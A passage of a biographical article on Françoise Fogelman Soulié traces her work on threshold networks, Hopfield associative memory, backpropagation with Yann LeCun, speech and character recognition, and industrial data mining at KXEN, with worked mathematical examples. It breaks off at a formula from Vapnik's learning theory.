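# The career of Françoise Fogelman Soulié in neural networks, data mining and AI policy

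## Her education, career in outline and early work on networks of simple units

Françoise Fogelman Soulié is a French mathematician and computer scientist. In the 1980s she led one of the first French research groups on neural networks, which are programs built from many simple connected units. She later worked at companies that sold character-recognition and data-mining software, taught at Tianjin University in China, and helped found Hub France IA, an association of companies and institutions that promotes the use of AI. In 2018 the European Commission appointed her to its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. She appears as Fogelman Soulié or Fogelman-Soulié on most of her scientific papers, and often as Soulié-Fogelman or Soulié in profiles and policy documents.

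Most of the biographical facts come from short profiles that she or her employers probably supplied. The OECD's *Françoise Soulie Fogelman*, an undated page, and Odigo's *Francoise Soulie Fogelman*, written for an event, open with nearly the same sentence about her specialism, school and doctorate, which suggests a common text. The OECD page also describes her in the present tense as head of a data-science team in Tianjin, although it bears the label of GPAI, an intergovernmental AI partnership that began in 2020, and The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* had already described the Tianjin post as a past one in 2018. A third profile, *Françoise Fogelman Soulié* on the lecture site VideoLectures, was written while she worked at the data-mining company KXEN and begins with her duties there.

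The evidence is firmer for her early years. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Françoise Fogelman-Soulié* dates her doctorate to 1985. In the journals, *Scaling laws for the attractors of Hopfield networks* (Weisbuch and Fogelman-Soulié, 1985) lists her at Paris V University and the Laboratoire de Dynamique des Réseaux in Paris, and *Energy Functions in Neural Networks with Continuous Local Functions* (Fogelman Soulié, Mejia and colleagues, 1989) lists her at the computer science laboratory of the Université de Paris-Sud in Orsay. The profiles agree on the order of her later posts but give no dates for them.

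| Date | Post or degree | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Doctorate, Grenoble | Mathematics Genealogy Project |
| 1985 | Paris V University and Laboratoire de Dynamique des Réseaux | Address in Weisbuch and Fogelman-Soulié |
| By 1989 | Université de Paris-Sud (Paris 11), Orsay, where she was a professor | Address in Fogelman Soulié and colleagues; profiles |
| Undated | Co-founder of Mimetics, a character-recognition company | *Françoise Fogelman Soulié* |
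| Undated | Head of data mining at Atos Origin, then of customer-relationship management at Business & Décision | The Innovator |
| Undated | Vice-president at KXEN, until the software company SAP bought it | The Innovator |
| Undated | Institut Mines-Télécom, on the big-data platform TeraLab | OECD |
| Over by 2018 | Professor at Tianjin University | The Innovator |
| 2018 | Member of the EU expert group; already co-founder of Hub France IA | The Innovator |

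She trained at the École normale supérieure, a selective French school for future researchers and teachers. The profiles agree on this, but none includes the years. François Robert supervised her Grenoble thesis, *Contributions à une théorie du calcul sur réseaux* ("Contributions to a theory of computation on networks"). Its jury is not listed in the Mathematics Genealogy Project. Her earliest dated academic post was at Paris V, but the printed address does not include her rank.

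By 1985 she had been publishing for five years, and she had started in a different field, game theory. The earliest paper in *Françoise Fogelman-Soulié*, her entry in the computer-science database csauthors, is "Asymptotic Value of Mixed Games" (1980). It concerns how to divide the proceeds of cooperation when a few players are large and infinitely many others are tiny. For a finite group, game theorists often use the Shapley value, which credits each player with what that player adds on joining, averaged over every possible order of arrival. This averaging can't be done directly for an infinite group, so to find the asymptotic value they divide the tiny players into finitely many small blocks, compute the Shapley value, and repeat with finer and finer blocks. If the results approach a limit, that limit is the asymptotic value, and the mathematical question is when such a limit exists.

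Suppose, for example, that one shareholder has a third of the votes, many small holders share the rest, and a simple majority wins. The big shareholder tips the vote if it arrives after small holders with between a sixth and a half of all votes, or between a quarter and three quarters of the small holders. This happens in half of the possible orders of arrival, so the big shareholder has half of the power with only a third of the votes.

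"Bivariate Negotiations as a Problem of Stochastic Terminal Control" (1983) treats bargaining over two issues at once as a problem of stochastic terminal control, in which a process moves from step to step partly by chance and the person steering it cares only about where it ends. The MaRDI portal, a catalogue of mathematical research, lists the paper among her work on its page *Françoise Fogelman-Soulié*. Neither database lists later work by her on games or bargaining, and from the early 1980s her subject was networks.

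### Threshold units and the energy function

A threshold unit is a simple artificial neuron. It adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a set value and 0 if it does not. An automata network is a set of simple connected units, each of which updates its state from the states of the units linked to it; the units may follow the threshold rule or some other rule. In the notation of Weisbuch and Fogelman-Soulié, xᵢ is the state of unit i, aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link from unit j to unit i, and bᵢ is the threshold of unit i. The update rule is:

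xᵢ becomes 1 if hᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 if hᵢ < 0, where hᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ − bᵢ

The units can update one at a time (sequentially) or all together (in parallel). In either case, the question is whether the network ever stops changing. A network of n units has 2ⁿ possible states, which is too many to check one by one unless the network is small.

An energy function settles the matter for networks with symmetric connections, meaning that aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ for every pair and no unit feeds itself. It is a number computed from the state of the network:

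E = −½ ΣᵢΣⱼ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢxᵢ

Suppose unit i updates while all the others stay as they were. Each link between i and another unit j occurs twice in the double sum, once as aᵢⱼ and once as aⱼᵢ. The two are equal, so the factor ½ cancels the doubling, and the part of E that depends on xᵢ comes to −xᵢhᵢ. If xᵢ changes by Δxᵢ, then, the energy changes by:

ΔE = −Δxᵢ · hᵢ

Under the update rule, a unit goes from 0 to 1 only when hᵢ is zero or positive. Then Δxᵢ is 1 and ΔE is −hᵢ, which is zero or negative. A unit goes from 1 to 0 only when hᵢ is negative. Then Δxᵢ is −1 and ΔE is hᵢ, which is negative. So E never rises. It stays level during a change only if hᵢ is exactly zero, and such a change always switches a unit on, so the network can never return to a state it has left. Since the number of states is finite, the network must reach a state that no update alters (a fixed point), provided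 that every unit keeps getting its turn.

Without symmetry, neither the argument nor its conclusion holds. For example, if unit 1 copies unit 2, unit 2 takes the opposite of unit 1, and they update in turn, the pair cycles through all four of its states forever.

In a symmetric pair with both weights set to 1 and both thresholds set to ½, each unit copies the other, and E = −x₁x₂ + ½x₁ + ½x₂. The states (0,0) and (1,1) have energy 0, and the states (1,0) and (0,1) have energy ½. If the pair starts at (1,0) and unit 1 updates first, its input is 0, below the threshold, so it switches off. The energy drops from ½ to 0, and the pair stays at (0,0). If unit 2 updates first, its input is 1, so it switches on and the pair stays at (1,1). The pair always comes to rest, and the order of updating determines which resting state it reaches.

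If both units update together, the network can alternate forever between two states. From (1,0), unit 1 copies the 0 and unit 2 copies the 1, which gives (0,1), and the next step returns the network to (1,0). Either change alone would lower E by ½, but that calculation holds the other unit fixed. When both units change, their joint effect on the product x₁x₂ adds back 1, cancelling the two reductions, so E stays at ½.

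Alternation between two states turns out to be the worst that can happen in a symmetric network under parallel updating. To prove it, one uses an energy that depends on two successive states:

E(t) = −ΣᵢΣⱼ aᵢⱼxᵢ(t)xⱼ(t−1) + Σᵢ bᵢ[xᵢ(t) + xᵢ(t−1)]

By the same reasoning as before, this quantity never rises, and (ties aside) it falls whenever the state at time t+1 differs from the state at time t−1. It must eventually stop falling. From then on, every state equals the state two steps earlier, so the network either stays in one state or alternates between two.

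### Settling times, Boolean networks and continuous units

In this work she collaborated mainly with Eric Goles, a Chilean mathematician who had also written a thesis at Grenoble, and Gérard Weisbuch, a physicist at the École normale supérieure in Paris. Pellegrin, Fogelman-Soulié and Goles Chacc (1985) made the energy argument a general method in *Decreasing energy functions as a tool for studying threshold networks*. Fogelman Soulié also wrote a chapter on such functions for the 1986 proceedings of a meeting at Les Houches.

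The method can be used to find out how long a network takes to settle, the subject of her "Transient length in sequential iteration of threshold functions" (1983). If every change lowers the energy by at least some fixed amount, the number of changes cannot exceed the energy's range divided by that amount. In the two-unit example, the range is ½ and every change lowers the energy by ½, so at most one change can occur. Goles and Odlyzko used the same kind of argument for a family of parallel networks in *Decreasing Energy Functions and Lengths of Transients for Some Cellular Automata* (1988). They found an energy that drops by at least 1 at each step until the final cycle begins, and thought the resulting bound could probably be improved.

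An energy function guarantees that a symmetric network settles, but the bound on how long this takes can also be too large to be useful. Goles and Martinez (1989), in *Exponential Transient Classes of Symmetric Neural Networks for Synchronous and Sequential Updating*, constructed symmetric networks of n units that need at least 2^(n/3) parallel steps to settle, and gave a bound of 2^(n/6) for sequential updating. With 60 units, the parallel figure is already above a million. This is consistent with the counting argument, because when the weights are whole numbers, the range of E is large enough for the energy to fall for that long only if some weights are enormous.

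Random Boolean networks are harder to analyse because in general they have no energy function of this sort. Each unit applies its own rule, drawn at random from the possible rules on 0s and 1s, and the links run one way. The biologist Stuart Kauffman had used them since 1969 as models of genes that switch one another on and off. In "Specific roles of the different Boolean mappings in random networks" (1982), Fogelman-Soulié, Goles and Weisbuch obtained rigorous results for networks whose units all follow one kind of rule (passing a signal on, AND/OR, or exclusive OR and its opposite) and used them to draw conclusions about mixed networks.

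The type of rule matters because some rules block change. An AND unit with one input stuck at 0 outputs 0 whatever its other input does, and that constant output may in turn freeze units further along. An exclusive-OR unit, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, passes on every change in a single input. The units that end up frozen form the stable core of the network. Fogelman-Soulié studied this core in *Frustration and stability in random Boolean networks* (1984), where she worked with circuits free of "frustration", a term from physics. A ring of units that each copy the one before can settle with every unit at 0 or every unit at 1. If one unit inverts its input instead, no assignment of 0s and 1s satisfies every link, so the ring is frustrated and never settles. Later physicists kept the idea of the core. In *Stability of the Kauffman Model* (2001), Bilke and Sjunnesson found that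 its average size grows roughly in proportion to the number of units, and explained this by how stability spreads from unit to unit.

By the end of the decade researchers were mostly training networks of continuous units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. In 1989 Fogelman Soulié and colleagues showed that these networks also have energy functions, and used them to derive results about how the networks behave. One way to construct such a function, if a unit's output is f(hᵢ) and f is a steadily rising curve, is to add the term ∫f⁻¹(s)ds to the binary energy E for each unit, integrating from a fixed starting value up to xᵢ. With the other units held still, the new E is a bowl-shaped function of xᵢ with its minimum at xᵢ = f(hᵢ), so updating a single unit moves it to that minimum. As f steepens into a jump, the added term approaches zero, leaving the binary energy.

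Others later extended the result. Feng (1997), in *Lyapunov Functions for Neural Nets with Nondifferentiable Input-Output Characteristics*, constructed energy functions for units whose output curve has corners, under both kinds of updating. Cosnard and Goles (1997), in *Discrete State Neural Networks and Energies*, determined which binary networks have an energy function. *Associative memory and dead neurons* (2024) derives energy functions that cover some networks with non-symmetric connections.

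### Associative memory

In 1982 the American physicist John Hopfield proposed using fixed points to store information, which made them interesting outside mathematics. His design was an associative memory, which retrieves a stored pattern from a damaged or incomplete copy. The patterns are strings of 0s and 1s, with one digit per unit. For each pattern, the weight between two units increases by 1 if their digits match and decreases by 1 if they differ. The resulting weights are symmetric, so the network settles, and if all goes well it settles on the stored pattern nearest to its starting state.

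A Hopfield network recalls its stored patterns well only up to a certain number of patterns. Hopfield's simulations with 30 and 100 units suggested a limit of about 0.15 patterns per unit, a claim that Weisbuch and Fogelman-Soulié corrected in 1985. Suppose a network of n units is in one of its m stored patterns. That pattern pushes each unit towards its correct state with a strength of about (n−1)/2. The other patterns add positive and negative terms that behave like a random walk of (n−1)(m−1)/2 steps, whose typical size is the square root of the number of steps. With 101 units and 6 patterns, the push is 50 and the typical noise is about 16, so a unit flips only if the noise exceeds three times its typical size.

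This is rare for any one unit, but perfect storage requires that it never happen in any of the n units for any of the m patterns, and a larger network has more units where it can. Weisbuch and Fogelman-Soulié calculated that the limit on m therefore grows as n/ln n, more slowly than n. For 100 units, the chance that all patterns are stable falls from 90 to 10 per cent as the number of patterns rises from 5 to 7. Hopfield's ratio would have allowed 15. Weisbuch and Fogelman-Soulié's simulations, with 50 to 500 units, gave limits slightly above the theoretical curve. They attributed the gap to the derivation's assumption that the noise at different units is independent, which is not strictly true.

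The calculation also led to a better design. Hopfield had set all thresholds to zero. Weisbuch and Fogelman-Soulié set each one to the average of the noise term, which amounts to using −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1 in the weighted sum. In the example, this raises the push to 100 and the noise only to about 22. The network can then store 11 patterns with the same ratio of push to noise that it previously had with 6, so its capacity roughly doubles. They acknowledged that the physicist William Little had already proposed the same choice, apparently for other reasons.

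They then asked how many errors a memory can correct. If d digits of the starting state are wrong, the push towards the correct pattern weakens by about 2d, while the noise stays about the same. With 10 wrong digits in the improved example, the push is still 80 against noise of 22, and most units will correct themselves at the first update. Sequential updating does slightly better than parallel, because units that have already been corrected help those updated later. These figures understate how many errors the network can correct, because they count only recoveries that take a single round. Fogelman-Soulié and Weisbuch (1987), in *Random Iterations of Threshold Networks and Associative Memory*, continued the study for units that update in random order.

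Other people provided full proofs. Komlos and Paturi (1988) showed that with fewer than n/(4 log n) patterns, the network very quickly corrects errors in up to about 2.4 per cent of the digits. They also showed that if the number of patterns is a small fixed fraction of n, the network still ends up near the right pattern, possibly with a few wrong digits. This largely reconciles the two estimates, because the limit is proportional to n if a few errors are acceptable and n/ln n if the pattern must be recovered exactly.

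All of this assumes that the stored patterns are random and unrelated to one another, which real data seldom are. Fogelman-Soulié had already tried using Hopfield's network to recognise letters, in a paper for a 1984 conference in Marseille. Neighbouring points in the image of a letter tend to have the same value, and the network could store fewer letters than the formula predicts.

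## The neural-network group in Paris and Orsay

While working on associative memory, Fogelman Soulié belonged to the Laboratoire de Dynamique des Réseaux (LDR, "network dynamics laboratory"), a small group in Paris. Its best-known student was Yann LeCun, later Facebook's chief AI scientist, whose memoir *When Machines Learn* (2019) covers these years. In a review of the memoir, *Un livre de Yann Le Cun* (JFB, 2024), Laurent Bloch writes that LDR's researchers held posts elsewhere, more or less squatted in their premises, and had one salvaged computer. The only members he names are Fogelman Soulié and LeCun.

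LeCun gave his own account on Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning*. In 1983 he found a French community that studied "automata networks" and self-organisation, almost certainly LDR and the people around it. They had little to do with neural networks at first, but they put him in touch with the few researchers abroad who were reviving the subject. Through them he discovered Hopfield's work and Geoffrey Hinton and Terry Sejnowski's work on Boltzmann machines, networks whose units switch on and off partly at random.

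LeCun had few other places to go in France. *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) recounts that researchers in symbolic AI, who programmed explicit rules, had long mocked and excluded people working on neural networks. The few French specialists in machine learning LeCun could find, including Yves Kodratoff at Orsay, used symbolic methods.

### LeCun's doctorate

LeCun had the main idea of his thesis before he met the group. As a student at the engineering school ESIEE Paris, he spent his free Wednesday afternoons in a research library reading papers from the 1960s. By about 1982 he had decided that one could train a network of several layers by sending some signal backwards through it. His school provided a grant, an office and computers, so he needed only an official supervisor. Maurice Milgram, who did not then work on neural networks, agreed. LeCun remembers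 him saying, "you look smart enough. I'll sign the papers for you." LeCun received his doctorate from Université Pierre et Marie Curie in 1987, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun*.

The Innovator's 2018 profile of Fogelman Soulié instead describes LeCun as one of 20 doctoral students she advised as a professor at Orsay. This can't be right as it stands, because LeCun's degree came from another university and her earliest known Orsay address dates from 1989, two years after he finished. The Mathematics Genealogy Project does not list him among her students either.

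The two versions can be reconciled if, as Bloch writes in his review, she directed the thesis informally because she did not yet hold the accreditation that French universities require of a supervisor. The dates fit, since she received her own doctorate in 1985, two years after LeCun started. She sat on LeCun's thesis jury with Milgram, Hinton, Bernard Angéniol and Jacques Pitrat, a leading figure in French symbolic AI, and published at least three papers with LeCun in 1987. But LeCun did not mention her to Mitchell, and he credited the community as a whole with his introductions. She was probably a mentor and collaborator who gave him a group to work in, rather than the source of the thesis's central idea.

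### Les Houches, 1985

The most important of those introductions came at a workshop she organised with Weisbuch and the neurobiologist Elie Bienenstock. It ran from 25 February to 8 March 1985 at Les Houches, in the French Alps, with NATO funding. Sixty-five mathematicians, computer scientists, physicists and biologists attended, and the organisers published 40 of the papers as Bienenstock, Fogelman Soulie and Weisbuch (1986), *Disordered Systems and Biological Organization*.

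The common theme was an analogy with spin glasses, alloys whose atoms act as tiny magnets that pull on one another in conflicting directions. A spin glass has many resting states, and an associative memory needs the same combination of stability and diversity. The book's sections run from automata theory through spin glasses, neural networks and optimisation to models of biological organisation. Her chapter, on energy functions, covered the mathematics linking the physicists' models to the computer scientists'.

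LeCun gave a talk on his learning method, published as Le Cun (1986), *Learning Process in an Asymmetric Threshold Network*. In his memoir, quoted by Bloch, he calls this meeting the real turning point of his professional life. Larry Jackel and four colleagues from Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, also contributed a chapter, and LeCun says the contacts he made at the meeting led to his job in their group three years later. He met Sejnowski at about the same time and Hinton later in 1985. Hinton was working on a similar method and could follow the mathematics of a paper that LeCun had published in French. He invited LeCun to speak at a 1986 summer school at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and then to come to Toronto as a postdoctoral researcher.

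The workshop's effect on the field as a whole is harder to establish. It brought French and American groups together before most of the work that made neural networks popular was published, but LeCun dates the real start of the "connectionist" community, as neural-network researchers then called themselves, to the 1986 summer school.

### Backpropagation and the 1987 papers

LeCun's method addressed a problem in training multilayer perceptrons, neural networks whose units are arranged in successive layers between input and output. The training examples specify what the last layer should output, but not what the "hidden" units in between should do. Hopfield's memory does not have this problem because its weights come directly from the stored patterns. Backpropagation trains a multilayer perceptron by passing the output error backwards to work out how much each hidden unit contributed to it.

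The units are continuous, so xᵢ = f(hᵢ) as before. If dᵢ is the desired output of a unit in the last layer, the error to reduce is:

C = ½ Σᵢ (xᵢ − dᵢ)²

Let δᵢ be the rate at which C changes with hᵢ, and let f′ be the slope of f. Then:

- for an output unit, δᵢ = (xᵢ − dᵢ) f′(hᵢ)
- for a hidden unit j, δⱼ = f′(hⱼ) Σᵢ aᵢⱼδᵢ, where the sum runs over the units that j feeds
- each weight aᵢⱼ changes by −η δᵢxⱼ, where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step

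Suppose a hidden unit feeds two output units, whose δ values are 0.1 and 0.05, through weights of 2 and −1. The weighted sum is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. If the slope at the hidden unit is 0.2, its δ is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. With η = 0.5, a weight carrying an input of 1 into this unit falls by 0.015. The calculation moves back layer by layer, so one forward pass and one backward pass are enough to adjust every weight in the network.

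This method doesn't work with threshold units, because their output is flat except where it jumps. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, and so is every δ. LeCun thinks this is why researchers in the 1960s, who mostly used binary units, failed to find a way to train several layers. His own early version, which he now regards as a relative of backpropagation, passed back a desired output for each hidden unit instead of a slope. The word "asymmetric" in his chapter's title distinguishes its networks from the group's earlier ones, whose symmetric weights guaranteed that the units would settle. A layered network doesn't need this guarantee, because signals pass through it only once.

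David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published their paper on backpropagation in 1986. The following year Fogelman Soulié, LeCun, Patrick Gallinari and Sylvie Thiria wrote several papers on learning in networks. The longest, *Automata networks and artificial intelligence* (1987), is a 54-page chapter in a book that Fogelman Soulié co-edited. The group presented *Learning on automata networks* (1987) at an AI congress in Marseille, and compared network architectures on test problems in a paper for an international conference in San Diego that June. These papers introduced backpropagation to French AI researchers and gave the group a standard training procedure, which it was still using for speech two years later.

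### The team at Orsay

She moved to Orsay's computer science laboratory, the Laboratoire de recherche en informatique (LRI), around 1989, when a paper on speech still listed her at EHEI, a computing school within Paris V. According to thesis records, Thiria received her doctorate from Paris V in 1989, and the ten students who followed, from Jérôme Loncelle in 1990 to Eric Menu in 1994, received theirs from Orsay. The move brought her to Kodratoff's university. He had co-edited a 1989 volume on machine learning that included a chapter by her, Gallinari, LeCun and Thiria.

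According to the OECD profile, she supervised 20 theses at Orsay. The Mathematics Genealogy Project confirms only half of these. It lists 12 students in all, including Thiria and Didier Benjamin, who graduated from another Paris university in 1997. Its records depend on voluntary contributions, so some students may be missing, and the profiles may also count informal supervision of the kind LeCun received.

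Léon Bottou, later a prominent machine-learning researcher, was among the ten. He had come to the group through LeCun, and the two spent about six months writing a neural-network simulator that the group's members later used commercially. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Léon Bottou* lists Fogelman Soulié as the supervisor of his 1991 thesis on the theory of learning in networks and its application to speech.

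### Recognising spoken digits

Speech was a demanding test for neural networks because an established method, dynamic time warping, already worked well. This method compares a recording with a stored reference for each word. Because people speak at different speeds, the program stretches and squeezes the recording in time to match each reference as closely as possible, then chooses the word with the smallest remaining difference. LIMSI, a laboratory in Orsay, had been developing such a system for years. In *Experiments with Time Delay Networks and Dynamic Time Warping* (1989), Bottou, Fogelman Soulié and two LIMSI researchers, Pascal Blanchet and Jean-Sylvain Liénard, compared that system with a neural network on the same recordings.

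Twenty-six people each said the ten French digits once. The first 16 speakers in alphabetical order supplied 160 recordings for training, and the other ten supplied 100 for testing, so both systems were tested on new voices. The researchers divided each recording into short overlapping frames and measured the energy of each frame in 16 frequency bands. To imitate careless cutting of the recordings, they placed each training word at four random positions in an 832-millisecond window, which gave 640 training patterns.

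Their network was a time-delay network, a multilayer perceptron that applies the same small detectors at successive moments. It had three stages:

- Eight detectors each examined three consecutive frames, moving forward two frames at a time.
- Eight further detectors each examined seven consecutive results of the first stage, which produced outputs at six positions in time.
- Ten output units, one per digit, received all 48 of those values.

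A detector keeps the same weights wherever it is applied, so it can find a sound early or late in the recording. Sharing weights also keeps the network small. The three stages need 384, 448 and 480 weights, about 1,300 in total, not counting thresholds. Separate weights at every position would bring the total to about 15,500, which is a lot to set from 160 recordings.

| | Time-delay network | Dynamic time warping |
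|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 100 test words | 99 (best of about 30 runs) | 99 |
| Training recordings | Randomly shifted | Precisely cut |
| Input | Energy in 16 frequency bands | Eight coefficients summarising the spectrum, plus mean energy |
| The one error | "Neuf" (9) taken for "quatre" (4) | Traced to a badly cut training reference |

The tie is less informative than it looks. Bottou and colleagues acknowledged that their set of recordings was too small to validate the result, and one error in 100 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5 per cent. The network's score was also the best of many training runs, measured on the test words. The average would be a fairer figure, although no run scored below 94 per cent and a few others matched the best. On the other hand, time warping had the advantage of better-cut recordings. It seemed very sensitive to how they were cut, but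 the researchers did not test it on recordings cut as badly as the network's.

To see what the network had learned, they sorted the activity of the 48 units before the output layer into eight types, so that each word became a sequence of six types. The sequence was the same in all four printed examples of "deux" (2). The sequences for "neuf" (9) were the least stable of any digit, which may help explain the one mistake. The types seemed to correspond to pieces of sound slightly longer than a phoneme, although the researchers did not claim that all of them were meaningful.

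Training took 90 minutes on an ordinary workstation. In *Convolutional Networks*, an account of his research, Bottou contrasts this approach with earlier work by Alex Waibel's team, whose time-delay networks needed weeks on a supercomputer to learn a few Japanese consonants. He attributes the shorter training time to stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example rather than after each pass through the whole training set. The group published a fuller comparison as *Speaker independent isolated digit recognition* (1990), and Bottou later extended the method to continuous speech.

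### Networks and classical statistics

The other comparison set multilayer perceptrons against discriminant analysis, a statistical method for sorting cases into known classes. With two classes, discriminant analysis looks for the weighted sum of the measurements that best separates them. If m₁ and m₂ are the average measurements of the two classes and S describes how the measurements vary within a class, the best weights are proportional to:

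S⁻¹(m₁ − m₂)

In a 1991 article in the journal *Neural Networks*, Gallinari, Thiria, Fouad Badran and Fogelman Soulié examined the relation between multilayer perceptrons and discriminant analysis. A network of linear units, which only add up their inputs, arrives at the same weights as discriminant analysis if it learns the class labels by minimising squared error. Any advantage of a multilayer perceptron therefore has to come from its nonlinear units. In the simulations of *Multilayer perceptrons and data analysis* (1988), perceptrons with such units outperformed discriminant analysis.

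The exclusive-OR rule shows how this can happen. One class contains the points (0,0) and (1,1), and the other contains (0,1) and (1,0). Both classes have the same mean, (½,½), so m₁ − m₂ is zero and discriminant analysis finds no direction that separates them. A network with two hidden units can separate them. One hidden unit switches on if at least one input is 1, and the other only if both are. The output unit subtracts the second from the first.

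The network's extra flexibility doesn't help when a straight boundary separates the classes about as well as any other. With few examples, it can even make classification worse, because the network may fit chance patterns in the training set. Still, the result let statisticians understand neural networks as an extension of a method they already used.

### Was it the first French team?

According to her VideoLectures profile, Fogelman Soulié directed "the first French research team on Neural Networks" at Paris 11. If the claim refers to Orsay, it is wrong, because at least two other groups were active before she moved there. Gérard Dreyfus led one of them at ESPCI, an engineering school in Paris. He wrote a chapter on network design with Léon Personnaz and Isabelle Guyon for the proceedings of Fogelman Soulié's workshop at Les Houches.

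The mathematician Robert Azencott founded the other, DIAM, in 1986. In Data Analytics Post's *The early days of artificial intelligence in France*, he described it as himself and a dozen doctoral students, working on image analysis and Boltzmann machines. He also recalled earlier French work on neural networks by Marc Mézard and other physicists at the École normale supérieure, by Christian Jutten and Jeanny Hérault in Grenoble, and by the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux. Separate work at Orsay included Marie Cottrell's 1988 thesis, *Modélisation de réseaux de neurones par des chaînes de Markov*, which came from the mathematics side of the university and had Azencott and Hérault on its jury.

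The groups were not always well known to outsiders. When Bottou asked to work with LeCun, around the start of 1987, he reportedly told LeCun that LeCun was the only person in France working on neural networks.

Her claim is stronger if it includes LDR, which was active by 1983 and which she gave as her address at Les Houches. But LDR was informal and, by LeCun's account, took up neural networks only gradually. Azencott remembers the early French neural-network researchers as mainly physicists and neurobiologists, and says that computer scientists working on vision joined them only in the early 1990s. Her team may therefore have been the first in French computer science to work on neural networks, though researchers in other fields had started earlier.

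## Character recognition, data mining and the professorship in Tianjin

Fogelman Soulié moved into business through character recognition, on which she had tried Hopfield's network in 1984. She co-founded Mimetics and became its chief scientific officer. According to her VideoLectures profile, the company sold a software development environment, and products and services for optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of text into characters a computer can process. All of them used neural networks. The profiles don't include the founding date or her partners' names. They list Mimetics after her professorship, but she was still supervising theses at Orsay in 1994, so the two jobs may have overlapped.

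*Multi-Modular Neural Network Architectures* (1993) is the best guide to her technical approach in these years. It deals with a practical problem in OCR. A program that reads forms should reject a smudge, or two letters stuck together, so that a person can look at it, instead of always naming the most likely character. The paper demonstrates a trade-off between recognising characters accurately and rejecting bad inputs.

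The conflict can arise with a multilayer perceptron, which is trained to tell one letter from another. It learns boundaries between the letters, so it can give a confident answer for a smudge that happens to fall far from any boundary. A method that compares the input with stored examples can detect that the smudge resembles none of them, but it may be worse at separating similar-looking letters.

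Her solution was to combine different algorithms in one system. Earlier modules extract features from the image and later ones recognise the character. Backpropagation runs through all the modules and trains them together, which adapts the features to the recogniser. This works for any module whose output changes smoothly with its input and weights.

The paper also discusses several criteria for rejection. A simple one is to reject a character when the two highest outputs are too close. If "4" scores 0.90 and "9" scores 0.05, the program accepts the 4; if they score 0.48 and 0.45, it rejects the character. If the program misreads 50 characters in 1,000, and rejecting the 60 least certain removes 35 of those mistakes, the error rate among accepted characters falls from 5 to 1.6 per cent, but a person has to retype 25 characters that the program had read correctly. Rejection also helps with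 segmentation, finding where one character ends and the next begins. The program can try several cuts and keep those that produce pieces it accepts.

The system performed about as well on handwritten characters as the best systems of its time and was eight times faster. The claim for face recognition is only that the system was "intended to work in the real world". Fogelman Soulie (1993) reviewed the approach more generally, including applications to speech, in *Multi-modular neural network-hybrid architectures*. It is unclear how much of this design went into Mimetics' products.

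### From neural networks to customer records

Her research was meanwhile moving towards a question that matters in business data, which is what to do with too many variables. "Variable selection with neural networks" (1996), written with Tautvydas Cibas, Gallinari and Sarunas Raudys, includes a method called Optimal Cell Damage. It trains a network on all the variables, estimates how much the error would rise without each one, and removes the least useful. The estimate for input i is:

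sᵢ = ½ Σⱼ Hⱼᵢwⱼᵢ²

Here wⱼᵢ is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and Hⱼᵢ measures how sharply the error curves upwards as that weight moves away from its trained value. If an input has weights of 2 and 1 with curvatures of 0.1 and 0.2, its score is 0.3. An input with two weights of 0.5, each with a curvature of 0.4, scores 0.1, so the method removes it first. The method adapts LeCun's earlier technique for removing single connections. Cibas and colleagues found that their neural methods selected variables significantly better than conventional statistical procedures did.

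The following year she and Gallinari published an edited book, *Industrial Applications of Neural Networks*. ESPCI's publication list includes two of the book's chapters, one on managing investment portfolios and one on modelling industrial processes.

At the IT-services company Atos, she headed data mining in the group that built data warehouses, the central databases where firms pool their records. Data mining finds predictive patterns in large datasets. She then became a partner at the consultancy Business & Décision, where she set up and ran the customer-relationship management (CRM) unit. CRM systems record a firm's dealings with its customers, and data mining can use those records to predict who will respond to an offer.

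Suppose a firm has 100,000 customers, a letter costs €1, each sale earns €30, and 2 per cent of customers would buy. Writing to everyone brings in €60,000 and costs €100,000, a loss of €40,000. If a model can pick out 10,000 customers of whom 6 per cent would buy, writing only to them brings in €18,000 and costs €10,000. The firm then makes a profit of €8,000, even though 94 per cent of the selected customers don't buy.

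Credit was a harder case because a bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A model trained only on accepted customers may be badly wrong about everyone else. Emmanuel Viennet, Fogelman Soulié and Benoit Rognier compared ways of correcting for this in a 2006 paper on "reject inference". They argued that no theory identified the best correction, so banks had to compare models on their own data. They also argued that the only valid approach was to use a control group.

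The control group here consists of applicants whom the bank would normally refuse but accepts anyway. For example, suppose a bank accepts 7,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 3 per cent of those accepted default. It also lends to a random 150 of the 3,000 it would have refused, and 30 of them, or 20 per cent, default. The default rate for all 10,000 applicants would then be about 8 per cent, not 3. The bank expects to lose money on these extra loans, so the cheaper statistical corrections are tempting.

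### KXEN and industrial data mining

KXEN sold software that built predictive models automatically. Fogelman Soulié led its business development, ran its programme for universities and became vice-president for innovation. She left when the German software company SAP bought KXEN, a purchase that SAP announced in September 2013.

Four of her publications from 2007 and 2008 in dblp's *BibTeX records* are about "industrial" or "industrialised" data mining, two of them written with KXEN's Erik Marcadé. At a European machine-learning conference in Antwerp in 2008, she argued that data mining had long been a niche technique, used only by experts and only for a few problems such as credit scoring and fraud. Companies, she said, now had datasets with thousands of variables and millions of records, and wanted hundreds of models. If a specialist needs three weeks per model, a hundred models take almost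 six years. She concluded that companies needed algorithms that could handle data on this scale, ways to check that hundreds of models were running correctly, and automated modelling.

The difficulty with automation is that a flexible model can fit accidents in its training data, and no specialist is there to notice. KXEN's answer drew on the work of the mathematician Vladimir Vapnik. One of his results states that, with probability 1 − η:

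true error ≤ training error + √{[h(ln(2N/h) + 1) + ln(4/η)] / N}

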